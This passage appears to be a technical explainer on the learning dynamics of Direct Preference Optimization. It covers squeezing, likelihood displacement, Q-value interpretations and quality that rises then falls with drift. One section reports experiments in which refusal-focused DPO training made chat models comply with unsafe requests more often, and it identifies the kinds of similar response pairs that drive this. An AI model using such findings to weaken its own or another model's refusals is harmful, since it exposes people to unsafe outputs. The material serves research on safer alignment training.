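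The problem is worst when the two responses are similar. Suppose two 20-token responses differ at one position, where the winner has a token it uses nowhere else. By the time the odds of the winner over the loser have grown by a factor of $e$, the odds of $\hat{y}$ over the winner have grown by a factor of $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000. If the two responses share no tokens and neither repeats one, the winner never falls behind $\hat{y}$. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping is a compromise, because stopping soon enough to protect similar pairs underfits the others. Experiments on language models look for a comparable pattern using the similarity between the model's internal representations (embeddings) of the two responses.

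How soon the winner's probability falls depends on vocabulary size. With 50,000 equally likely tokens and the same 20-token pair, it rises until the favored token's score reaches about 7.9 and drops below its starting value only when the score reaches about 10.4. By then, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ has fallen to about 0.12. If training stopped earlier, the winner would still be more likely than it was at the start.

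A real language model takes the preceding tokens into account, so it can learn to prefer b after a without writing b everywhere. The bag-of-words policy exaggerates how much the positions share updates, but partial sharing can still shift probability to a poor response. Suppose the model has separate scores for the two positions, and an update to the second position carries over to the first at a quarter of its strength. When the scores for b and c reach +4 and −4 in the second position, they are +1 and −1 in the first. The winner "ab" now has a probability of 0.24, more than twice its starting value, but "bb" has 0.65. A developer who checked only the compared responses would see the winner improve and miss the rise in "bb".

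### Tracing one update through the network

How much one response's update affects another in a real network depends on the weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for it. Suppose a training step uses a context $u$, meaning a prompt and the tokens written so far, and we want to know what happens to next-token probabilities in another context $o$. For a learning rate $\eta$,

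$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in context $u$. $K$ measures how strongly a change to those logits affects the logits in context $o$, and is large when both sets of logits depend on the same weights in similar ways. $A$ converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their probability-weighted average.

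Ren and Sutherland illustrate $K$ with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 raises the network's probability of "4" for that picture and for pictures of a 9, which look similar. Predictions for digits that look different barely change.

The formula holds for small steps, with an error of order $\eta^2$. To explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They check this assumption on digits and language models. In a tabular policy with separate logits for every context, $K$ is zero between different contexts, so an update in one context does not change the policy in any other.

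### The squeezing effect

DPO pushes the loser's probability down, and a downward push can have odd side effects under softmax. Take a single context and suppose that training does nothing except lower the probability of one token $l$. The gradient of $\log \pi_l$ with respect to the logits is $1 - \pi_l$ for $l$ itself and $-\pi_i$ for every other token $i$. A step of size $\varepsilon$ against this gradient changes the logits by

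$$\Delta z_l = -\varepsilon(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\varepsilon\,\pi_i \quad (i \neq l)$$

The more likely a token already is, the more its logit rises. Softmax then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\Delta z}$ and divides by the weighted average of these multipliers. For any step size, the probability of token $l$ must fall because it has the smallest multiplier, and the probability of the most likely other token must rise because it has the largest. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove it for logistic regression with several classes.

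What happens to the tokens in between depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, token $i$ gains only if

$$\pi_i > \sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_l$$

The sum of squares is large when a few tokens dominate, so the threshold is high when the distribution is peaked. A small $\pi_l$ also raises the threshold. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland, who report that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is peaked and when the rejected token was already unlikely.

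In the next table, three other tokens share the remaining probability in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1 in both cases, and the step size is 1:

| Token | Before (unlikely loser) | After | Before (likely loser) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.796 | 0.350 | 0.516 |
| B | 0.198 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Loser | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.315 |

When the loser starts at 0.5, the probability it loses goes to all three other tokens, but mostly to A. When it starts at 0.01, it can lose at most 0.01, yet A still gains 0.103. More than nine tenths of that gain comes from B and C, which the update didn't target. If B is a good answer and A a mediocre one, pushing down an answer the model hardly ever gave has made the model worse.

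*SPS* (2026) describes the same effect outside DPO, in reinforcement learning of language models, where updates against low-scoring samples can concentrate the output on a few dominant tokens.

### Why squeezing needs more than one context

This derivation leaves out the winner. Suppose the winner is B, and the model chooses between B and the loser in the same context. Raising B with the same step size changes the logits by −0.693 for A, +0.802 for B, −0.099 for C and −0.010 for the loser. Lowering the loser changes them by +0.693, +0.198, +0.099 and −0.990, respectively. When the two sets of changes are added, those to A and C cancel exactly, leaving +1 for B and −1 for the loser.

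This matches the tabular result. With the unlikely loser from the table, the new probabilities are 0.520 for A, 0.403 for B, 0.074 for C and 0.003 for the loser. The winner's probability has doubled, and the dominant token's has fallen. DPO therefore causes no squeezing when a policy has one free logit per response and both responses answer the same prompt, however unlikely the loser is.

In a language model, the cancellation works only through the first token where the two responses differ. Suppose the winning summary of the Reddit post about a beach date begins "Man wants tips" and the losing one begins "Man has never". After "Man", training pushes "wants" up and "has" down in the same context, and the side effects cancel if these are the only pushes there. After "Man has", only the loser continues, so training pushes "never" down with no upward push to offset it, and the most likely alternative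 to "never" becomes more likely.

On its own, this squeezing would matter little, because it changes only what the model writes after "Man has", and the same training makes that opening less likely. For squeezing to affect the model's output in general, the update has to spread from the loser's contexts to others through shared weights. $K$ represents this spread in Ren and Sutherland's formula, and their DPO version has separate $K$ terms for the winner's and the loser's contexts. They acknowledge that the effect can be more complicated than in the single-token proof when DPO pushes the winner up as well as the loser down, and text is generated token by token.

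DPO's fading gradient limits squeezing less than one might expect. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small language model, Pythia-410M, on dialogue preferences. On average, the log-probability of the losers fell by 26.35 and that of the winners by 11.90. A loser with the average fall is about 280 billion times less likely than before. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with these changes has a margin of only 1.45, and the weight on its gradient is still 38% of its starting value. Mouiche and Bahi argue that this continued pressure on already unlikely losers causes most of the harm.

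### Looking for squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs, first imitating the winners and then running DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probability of many other responses, including rephrased winners and losers, answers to different questions and random sentences.

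During DPO, the losers' probability fell fastest, followed by that of rephrased losers, rephrased winners and the winners themselves. $K$ would lead us to expect this order, because a rephrased answer receives a weaker version of the push on the original. But none of the tracked responses became more likely, so the lost probability must have gone to other responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the general decline to squeezing, a global effect that adds to the direct push on each response and the weaker pushes on similar ones.

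To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the preceding tokens at each position in a winning response and summed the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger rise than the winners' own log-probability had shown during imitation training (−130 to −90). Mouiche and Bahi found a smaller rise of 5.85 in a similar measure.

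These results show that the model's next-token choices became much more concentrated. They don't identify a response that gained the probability, because each likeliest token was chosen given the winner's preceding text, not the likeliest tokens at earlier positions. They also don't show that the gains went to tokens the model favored before DPO, as squeezing predicts, because Ren and Sutherland took the likeliest token from the current model at each point in training, so it could change. In the bag-of-words example, the likeliest token's probability also rises, from 0.33 to 0.98, even though all tokens start out equally likely. Tracking a fixed set of tokens chosen before DPO begins would show whether the original favorites gained the probability.

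The two mechanisms would also produce different kinds of bad response. Squeezing raises the probability of whatever the reference policy already preferred, which may be sensible text. The bag-of-words mechanism favors text full of the tokens that distinguish winners from losers, even if the reference policy would rarely write it. Both could lead to repetitive text. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain the repeated phrases that other researchers have seen in language models' output.

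### Making the loser likelier first

A stronger test is to change how likely the losers are before DPO. If squeezing is worst when they are unlikely, making them more likely should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland did this by training the model to imitate both the winners and the losers before running the usual DPO. As predicted, other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the sum for the most likely tokens rose more slowly.

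The generated answers improved too. Before DPO, the model that had imitated the losers won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary model, with either ChatGPT or Claude as judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, those win rates fell to 67% and 54%.

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the comparison on Pythia-410M and obtained a more mixed result:

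| Change in average log-probability | Ordinary DPO | DPO after imitating both responses |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | −11.90 | −12.20 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 | −20.27 |
| Winner minus loser | +14.45 | +8.86 |

Unrelated responses lost less probability, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland, but the winners lost as much as before. So the loser's low starting probability seems to explain part of the decline in unrelated responses but not the decline in winners. Tokens that winners and losers share could be one cause of the winners' decline, since the bag-of-words model predicts that the winner's probability will fall even when both responses start out equally likely.

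The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loser's probability, because the extra imitation training also raises the probability of similar responses and gives the model more examples of ordinary answers. Ren and Sutherland note that many losers are reasonable responses, so some of the improvement in quality may come from the extra examples.

### Logits as estimates of value

Rafailov and colleagues' reading of logits as estimates of value leads to another explanation. More exactly, they interpret each logit as a Q-value divided by $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value estimates the total reward from taking an action now and acting well afterward. Let $c_i$ be the prompt together with the tokens before $y_i$. Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy trained with DPO corresponds to some reward for each token that satisfies

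$$Q(c_i, y_i) = r(c_i, y_i) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid c_i) + V(c_{i+1}), \qquad V(c) = \beta \log \sum_{y} e^{Q(c,y)/\beta}$$

This is a soft Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action in terms of the value $V$ of the situation it leads to. The value after the final token is zero. The policy is $\pi(y \mid c) = e^{(Q(c,y) - V(c))/\beta}$.

The sum in $V$ includes every token in the vocabulary, and most of them never follow that text in the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues therefore suggest that DPO may suffer from "OOD bootstrapping", a known problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. They think this could explain why a model that fits its preference labels well may still write poor responses.

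In ordinary Q-learning, the algorithm observes a reward and moves its estimate of $Q(c_i, y_i)$ toward that reward plus its own estimate of $V(c_{i+1})$. If the network overestimates some action that the data doesn't contain, $V(c_{i+1})$ is too high. The update copies the error into the estimate for the previous step, and later updates copy it further back. The algorithm therefore learns to head for situations that it overvalues because of an action missing from the data.

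DPO has no update of this kind. To see what the equation adds, put $Q = \beta \log \pi + V$ into it and solve for the reward:

$$r(c_i, y_i) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid c_i)} + V(c_i) - V(c_{i+1})$$

When we add up the per-token rewards over a whole response, every $V$ cancels except the prompt's, so the total is the response's implicit reward plus $V(c_1)$. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V(c_1)$ cancels when we subtract their totals, leaving the ordinary DPO margin. The per-token reward is defined as whatever makes the equation true, so any network's logits satisfy it, even before training.

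Unseen tokens affect the DPO loss only through the softmax denominator. Suppose that after some text that occurs only in the loser, the model has three equally likely next tokens: the loser's own token, and d and e, which never follow that text in the data. Raising d's logit by 5 lowers the probability of the loser's token from 0.333 to 0.007. At $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 0.39 to the margin and reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.516. DPO therefore raises the logits of unseen tokens in the loser's contexts, each in proportion to the token's current probability, which is the squeezing update derived above. In the winner's contexts, it lowers the logits of unseen tokens.

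Bootstrapping and normalization would affect the text before d differently. Raising d's logit also raises the value $V$ at that point by 0.39. Q-learning would pass this increase back and make the text before d more likely. In DPO with separate logits for every context, the probability of that text doesn't change. With shared weights it may rise or fall, but any change comes from $K$.

Rafailov and colleagues predict that a smaller $\beta$ makes the problem worse, and there is also a simpler reason to expect this. Their argument about overestimates is correct if the Q-values stay the same while $\beta$ changes. But a network outputs logits, which are Q-values already divided by $\beta$, and the same logits give the same softmax probabilities at any $\beta$. In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ means that the logits have to move further to reach a given margin, so changes to shared weights have more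 opportunity to shift probability elsewhere. This explanation doesn't involve bootstrapping but also predicts a larger shift at small $\beta$, so finding one wouldn't favor either account.

The Q-value interpretation therefore seems to redescribe normalization rather than add a cause. A method that trained token values with an explicit Bellman update could have the problem Rafailov and colleagues describe, but standard DPO has no step that copies an error in one token's value to an earlier token's value.

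## Do language models show the same shift, and does it lower quality?

Researchers could add up the probability of every unseen response on the tree with 27 action sequences, but nobody can do this for a language model. For long responses, the total would not be very informative, because unseen responses have nearly all the probability from the start. If the data compares about five summaries of a Reddit post, each with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, reducing all of those probabilities to zero would raise the total for unseen responses by only about $10^{-16}$.

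What matters for long responses is which unseen responses gain probability from other unseen responses, and whether the gainers are worse. Researchers look for this by tracking the probability of a few chosen responses, or by sampling text from the model and judging it. These observations support different conclusions:

| Observation | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A winner and its loser both become less likely | Other responses to the prompt gain exactly the amount lost | How good those responses are |
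| The average log-probability of the winners falls | The policy has moved away from the distribution of winners | Whether the winners lost probability in total |
| The likeliest next tokens after a winner's text gain probability | The model's choices at those points are more concentrated | Whether any complete response gained |
| Fewer samples belong to some class, such as refusals | That class has lost about that much probability | Which individual responses gained |
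| A judge rates the samples lower on average | Probability has moved toward responses that the judge rates lower | Whether missing comparisons caused the move |

A falling average log-probability is especially easy to misread, because it can fall even when the winners' total probability stays the same. Suppose a prompt has two winners from different pairs, each with a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-probability falls by 0.51, although the total is still 1.

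### Quality rises and then falls

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the Reddit summaries, then ran DPO, IPO and SLiC for one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs. They used seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations of size, loss and $\beta$. Each trained model then summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 judged whether its summary was better than the one in the dataset. They randomized the order of the two summaries because such judges can favor a summary based on its position.

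The training data contain no pairs for the held-out posts, so every summary of them counts as OOD, before and after training. The experiment therefore tests how training on some posts changes what the model writes about others. The tree can't show this because it has only one prompt.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When a small $\beta$ allowed a lot of drift, most runs did best within the first quarter of the pass and then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the pass is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues measured quality at only a few points in each run, so the true peak may lie somewhat earlier or later.

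The 1B model drifted much further from the reference model than the larger ones did under the same settings, and its quality started to decline almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC did, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target may have helped by giving training a point at which to stop.

To describe the hump, they borrowed a formula that Leo Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF in 2023:

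$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $R$ was a trusted reward model's score in the RLHF work and the GPT-4 win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' work. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

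The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall with distance but don't favor this formula.

Individual points on these curves are noisy. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, because repeated runs with different random seeds would have cost too much. A small difference between two values of $\beta$ could be due to chance. The general pattern is more credible because it recurs across losses and model sizes, and again with DPO and SLiC on a different model (Gemma 2 2B) and a dialogue dataset.

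A developer couldn't have found the peak by watching the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the share of preference labels that the implicit rewards predicted correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss didn't predict quality any better.

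The hump shows that probability moved toward summaries that GPT-4 rates lower. Missing comparisons could cause this, but so could misspecification, such as a learned preference for length. Rafailov and colleagues tested the role of length on the 2.8B model by adding a length penalty. Quality still declined at high KL divergence, and may have declined more, so length can't be the whole explanation.

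Length did matter, though. They fitted a straight line to predict each sampled summary's log-ratio from its length. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and more when training stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on simple features such as length, even in new text where those features no longer indicate quality.

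### Why winners can lose probability in successful training

Several groups have found that DPO makes the winning responses less likely as well as the losing ones. This drop may be a symptom of the shift toward unseen responses, but Rafailov and colleagues present an argument, which they credit to the earlier paper *From r to Q\**, for expecting it even when training goes well.

Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses before running DPO. If the reference has learned to imitate them closely, averaging over the winners is roughly the same as averaging over the reference policy's own responses:

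$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's responses, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the trained policy's. Forward KL is never negative, so the average on the left starts at zero and falls below zero after any change to the policy, good or bad.

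In the example with two winners, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce exactly the move from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.9, 0.1)$ if the first response had a reward 0.22 higher than the second. The new policy would then be better than the old one, even though the winners' average log-probability has fallen.

The approximation fails when the winners come from somewhere else. Call their distribution $q$. Then, exactly,

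$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The average rises if training brings the policy closer to $q$ and falls if it takes the policy further away. Fine-tuning on the winners makes the first term small, so the average can't rise much. It can rise much more if another model wrote the winners and the reference never learned to imitate them. If it falls in that case, the policy has moved away from responses that training was meant to make more likely. This could still be an improvement, since a winner is only better than its own loser and may be mediocre.

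Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the square root of the winners' average fall in log-probability on held-out pairs. Quality again rose while the winners became moderately less likely, then fell once they became much less likely. The researchers conclude that a fall in the winners' probability needn't be a problem and is even necessary for improvement.

The first part of that conclusion fits the evidence well. The second holds only to the extent that the reference matches the distribution of winners. The plot shows that the fall and the improvement happened together in these runs, but it doesn't show that a method that kept the winners' probability high would have done worse. The argument also doesn't establish which responses gain probability, so a fall of the same size can accompany a better policy or a worse one.

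### How far the probabilities move

Recent measurements by Mouiche and Bahi show that the size of the fall depends heavily on the model. The table gives average changes in log-probability after ordinary DPO on dialogue preferences. The last column is the average margin that these changes imply at the $\beta$ of 0.1 that they used:

| Model | Winners | Losers | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 1.45 |
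| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.08 |

LLaMA-7B had hardly learned the preferences, so its result doesn't show that it is immune. Its margin was 0.08, and a pair with that margin has a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.69 before training. We don't know how far its winners would have fallen if training had separated the pairs as widely as it did in Pythia-410M. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's winners gained 1.13, while Pythia-410M's lost 7.33.

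The shift also depends on the loss function. When they trained Pythia-410M on the dialogue data with IPO, the winners fell by only 0.95. Unrelated responses fell by 7.82, compared with 27.55 under DPO. IPO still separated winners from losers by 8.48, a little under 60% of the separation under DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also found less drift with IPO on much larger models.

In a separate test on Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi report that the winners fell by 4.84 under ordinary DPO rather than 11.90, although they say the amount of training was the same. The winners fell in both tests, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

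A fall of 11.90 may also be less dramatic than it sounds. It makes a whole response about 150,000 times less likely, but if the response has 100 tokens, each token becomes only about 11% less likely on average. Small changes in the model's word choices could produce this without harming its writing, so we have to look at what the model writes to find out whether quality fell.

### The best outputs come at moderate winner probabilities

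Shi, Land and colleagues at University College London and the AI company Cohere tracked both winner probabilities and output quality in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a private dataset. The training methods were DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an added term that supports the winner's probability. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

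Quality was usually highest when the preferred responses had a middling probability. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fit this relation with about a quarter less error than a straight line. The models that combined the most likely preferred responses with the least likely rejected ones did not produce the best results. In DPO and IPO runs, quality could fall when the gap between the two probabilities was very large, especially after about 1,000 updates.

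Shi and colleagues think that a modest fall in the probability of preferred responses can improve open-ended answers by making them more varied. Models that gave these responses lower probability used a wider range of word sequences across their answers. But they also scored worse on two sets of factual questions, so the same fall can hurt factual recall.

They also looked for signs that the fall had gone too far. One measure was the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when those tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. During DPO and IPO training, entropy first rose and then fell, often peaking at about the same time as quality. They interpreted the later fall in entropy as a sign that the winner's tokens had become less likely than other candidates, some of them irrelevant or nonsensical.

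With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the model produced other tokens more often. Shi and colleagues warn that this can lead to random output or a sudden switch to another language.

These patterns don't fit a single mechanism. Squeezing concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely, which could explain the late fall in entropy under DPO and IPO. It doesn't explain the earlier rise in entropy or the spread of probability in the hinge runs.

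The quality scores come from a private reward model. It ranked first on a public benchmark for such models, but it may share some of the biases of the preference data. Still, its scores rise and then fall, the same pattern that Rafailov and colleagues found with GPT-4 as the judge, on different models and a different task.

### From "No" to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses become less probable while the loss improves. They used single-token answers to see directly which responses gained probability. They call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

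They asked models whether they would say a given statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes" or "Never". After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. They repeated this with ten random prompts for each pair and kept only the runs in which the loss fell steadily:

| Model | Training pair | Largest drop in the winner's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
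|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". Opposite answers gained probability when the two compared answers had similar meanings. When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability mostly moved between versions of "Yes" that differed only in capitalization or a leading space.

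The drops in the table are the largest between any two moments in training, so they can exaggerate the net effect. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27 at its lowest, but after 25 updates it was still 0.42 above where it had started. When the same model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, had risen by about 0.40 after five updates. By the 25th update that rise had largely reversed, and a lowercase "no" had gained 0.90, which is a mostly harmless change of spelling. Whether a developer ends up with a model that gives the wrong answer can therefore depend on when they stop training.

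Razin and colleagues saw such drops with IPO as well, and in models trained without the initial fine-tuning. The forward-KL argument relies on that fine-tuning, so it can't be the only explanation for why preferred responses lose probability.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

A language model computes each next-token logit from two vectors. The hidden embedding $h$ represents the text so far, and each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own unembedding $W_z$. The logit of $z$ is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. For a pair of one-token answers, the difference in log-probability that DPO tries to increase is

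$$\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l) = (W_w - W_l) \cdot h$$

The gradient therefore moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which changes the logit of every other token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$. If the two answers are similar, most of what they have in common cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with the winner's meaning, and an unrelated or opposite token may lie further along it.

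A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this works. Let "No" have the unembedding $(2, 1)$, "Never" $(2, -1)$ and "Yes" $(-2, 3)$. The first coordinate separates the negative answers from the positive one, but it is the same for "No" and "Never", so the difference between them is $(0, 2)$. Start with $h = (2, 0)$, keep the unembeddings fixed and let training change only $h$:

| Second coordinate of $h$ | "No" (winner) | "Never" (loser) | "Yes" (unseen) | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
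|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.500 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 | 0.982 | 0.263 |

The loss falls throughout, while the winner's probability rises to 0.965 and then nearly all of it shifts to "Yes". In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings. This adds a term proportional to $\|h\|^2$ that favors the winner, so the outcome depends on the relative sizes of the vectors. Razin and colleagues found that, for every model and answer pair in their main one-token experiment, the larger component of $W_w - W_l$ was at right angles to the winner's unembedding, as their explanation requires.

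The paper also proves that if the hidden embedding $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, a one-token winner never becomes less likely. The upward push on the winner then offsets any squeezing, as it does in a tabular policy. Displacement is possible here only because the hidden embedding changes.

### Measuring similarity in longer responses

For longer responses, the hidden embedding at each position matters as well. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

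$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability. The first term represents how pushing the loser down also pushes down a winner with similar embeddings, and the second represents the direct upward push on the winner. In the exact formula, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. More than two thirds of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested, so the score simplifies the formula by setting them all to one.

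The score also depends on response length. If $H_w = (3, 1)$ and $H_l = (1, 3)$, the score is $6 - 10 = -4$. If $H_l$ is instead $(3, 2)$, which points in a direction closer to that of $H_w$, the score is 1. But if $H_l = (6, 2)$, the score is 10, and the loser might simply be twice as long as the winner.

To test the score, the researchers took groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback with low, medium or high scores and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the preferred responses rose in the groups with the lowest scores, but at higher scores it fell, and the drop grew with the score. They got similar results with IPO and on another dataset, AlpacaFarm.

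They also ranked pairs by edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other. It didn't predict which winners would fall. This is some evidence against explaining the fall mainly by shared tokens, as the bag-of-words model would. But pairs with high CHES scores often had a loser longer than the winner, so the CHES test can't separate the effect of similar embeddings from that of length.

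### Refusal training that made models comply

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each of 435 unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from each model. They labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

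The models refused less often afterward. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. A classifier labeled each sampled response as a refusal or a non-refusal, so these percentages estimate the total probability of all refusals. For Llama, about 41 percentage points of probability moved from refusing to complying.

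For more than 70% of the prompts, both compared responses were refusals, so a response that complied was OOD. We can roughly estimate the minimum rate at which Llama gave such responses. If the 70% figure holds for its training prompts, the other prompts can account for at most 30 points of its 66.6% non-refusal rate. At least 36.6 points must then come from prompts where both compared responses were refusals, so Llama complied with more than half of those. Probability therefore moved to bad responses that were not in the comparisons, even on the training prompts. The model had written both responses in every pair, so text from another model can't be the cause.

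The models trained on about 370 pairs in batches of 32, which gives only a dozen updates. For each model, the researchers chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, which was ten times the rate that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. A lower learning rate might have done less damage.

To find the pairs responsible, they ranked them by a length-corrected CHES score. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the two-refusal pairs, or only the pairs with two non-refusals, reduced the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

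Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that made refusal rates fall again. Filtering also raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term to the loss did.

However, the filtered dataset has only about 18 pairs (5% of 370), so with the stated settings one pass is a single update. Some of the benefit may come from training less, and a comparison with a random 5% of the pairs would have helped test this. But less training can't explain why refusals increased above their starting level.

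Another test used nearly the full number of prompts, but each pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer, written by other models and labeled by people. The preferred responses became more likely, and the refusal rate didn't collapse. This supports the idea that clearly different responses make safer training pairs, although the learning rate was also one fifth as high, which may have helped.

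Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually does this kind of harm. Developers have used it successfully to improve general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. An ordinary request has many good answers, so probability can easily shift from one to another. But when nearly every acceptable response is a refusal, making refusals less likely mostly makes unacceptable responses more likely.

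## Do a separate reward model or fresh samples avoid the problem?

DPO omits RLHF's separate reward model and the new responses that the policy generates during training. Restoring them doesn't determine how likely responses outside the preference data should be. The reward model learns from the same pairs, so its scores for all other responses are extrapolations, and RLHF then trains the policy on those scores. RLHF helps if these extrapolations are more accurate than DPO's, or if the KL penalty limits the damage when they are wrong.

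### Every RLHF solution also minimizes the DPO loss

In their Theorem 4.1, Xu and colleagues assume that both stages of RLHF reach their exact optimum. They show that every policy RLHF can then produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be produced by RLHF.

To prove the first half, take a reward function $r$ with the lowest possible loss on the pairs. Its optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and the implicit reward of that policy is $r$ up to a constant, so the margins and the loss are the same. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then be a reward function with a lower loss than $r$. So if RLHF produces a policy that exploits an error in the reward model, that policy is also one of DPO's solutions.

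For the second half they give a counterexample with three responses and one label, which prefers response 1 to response 2:

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

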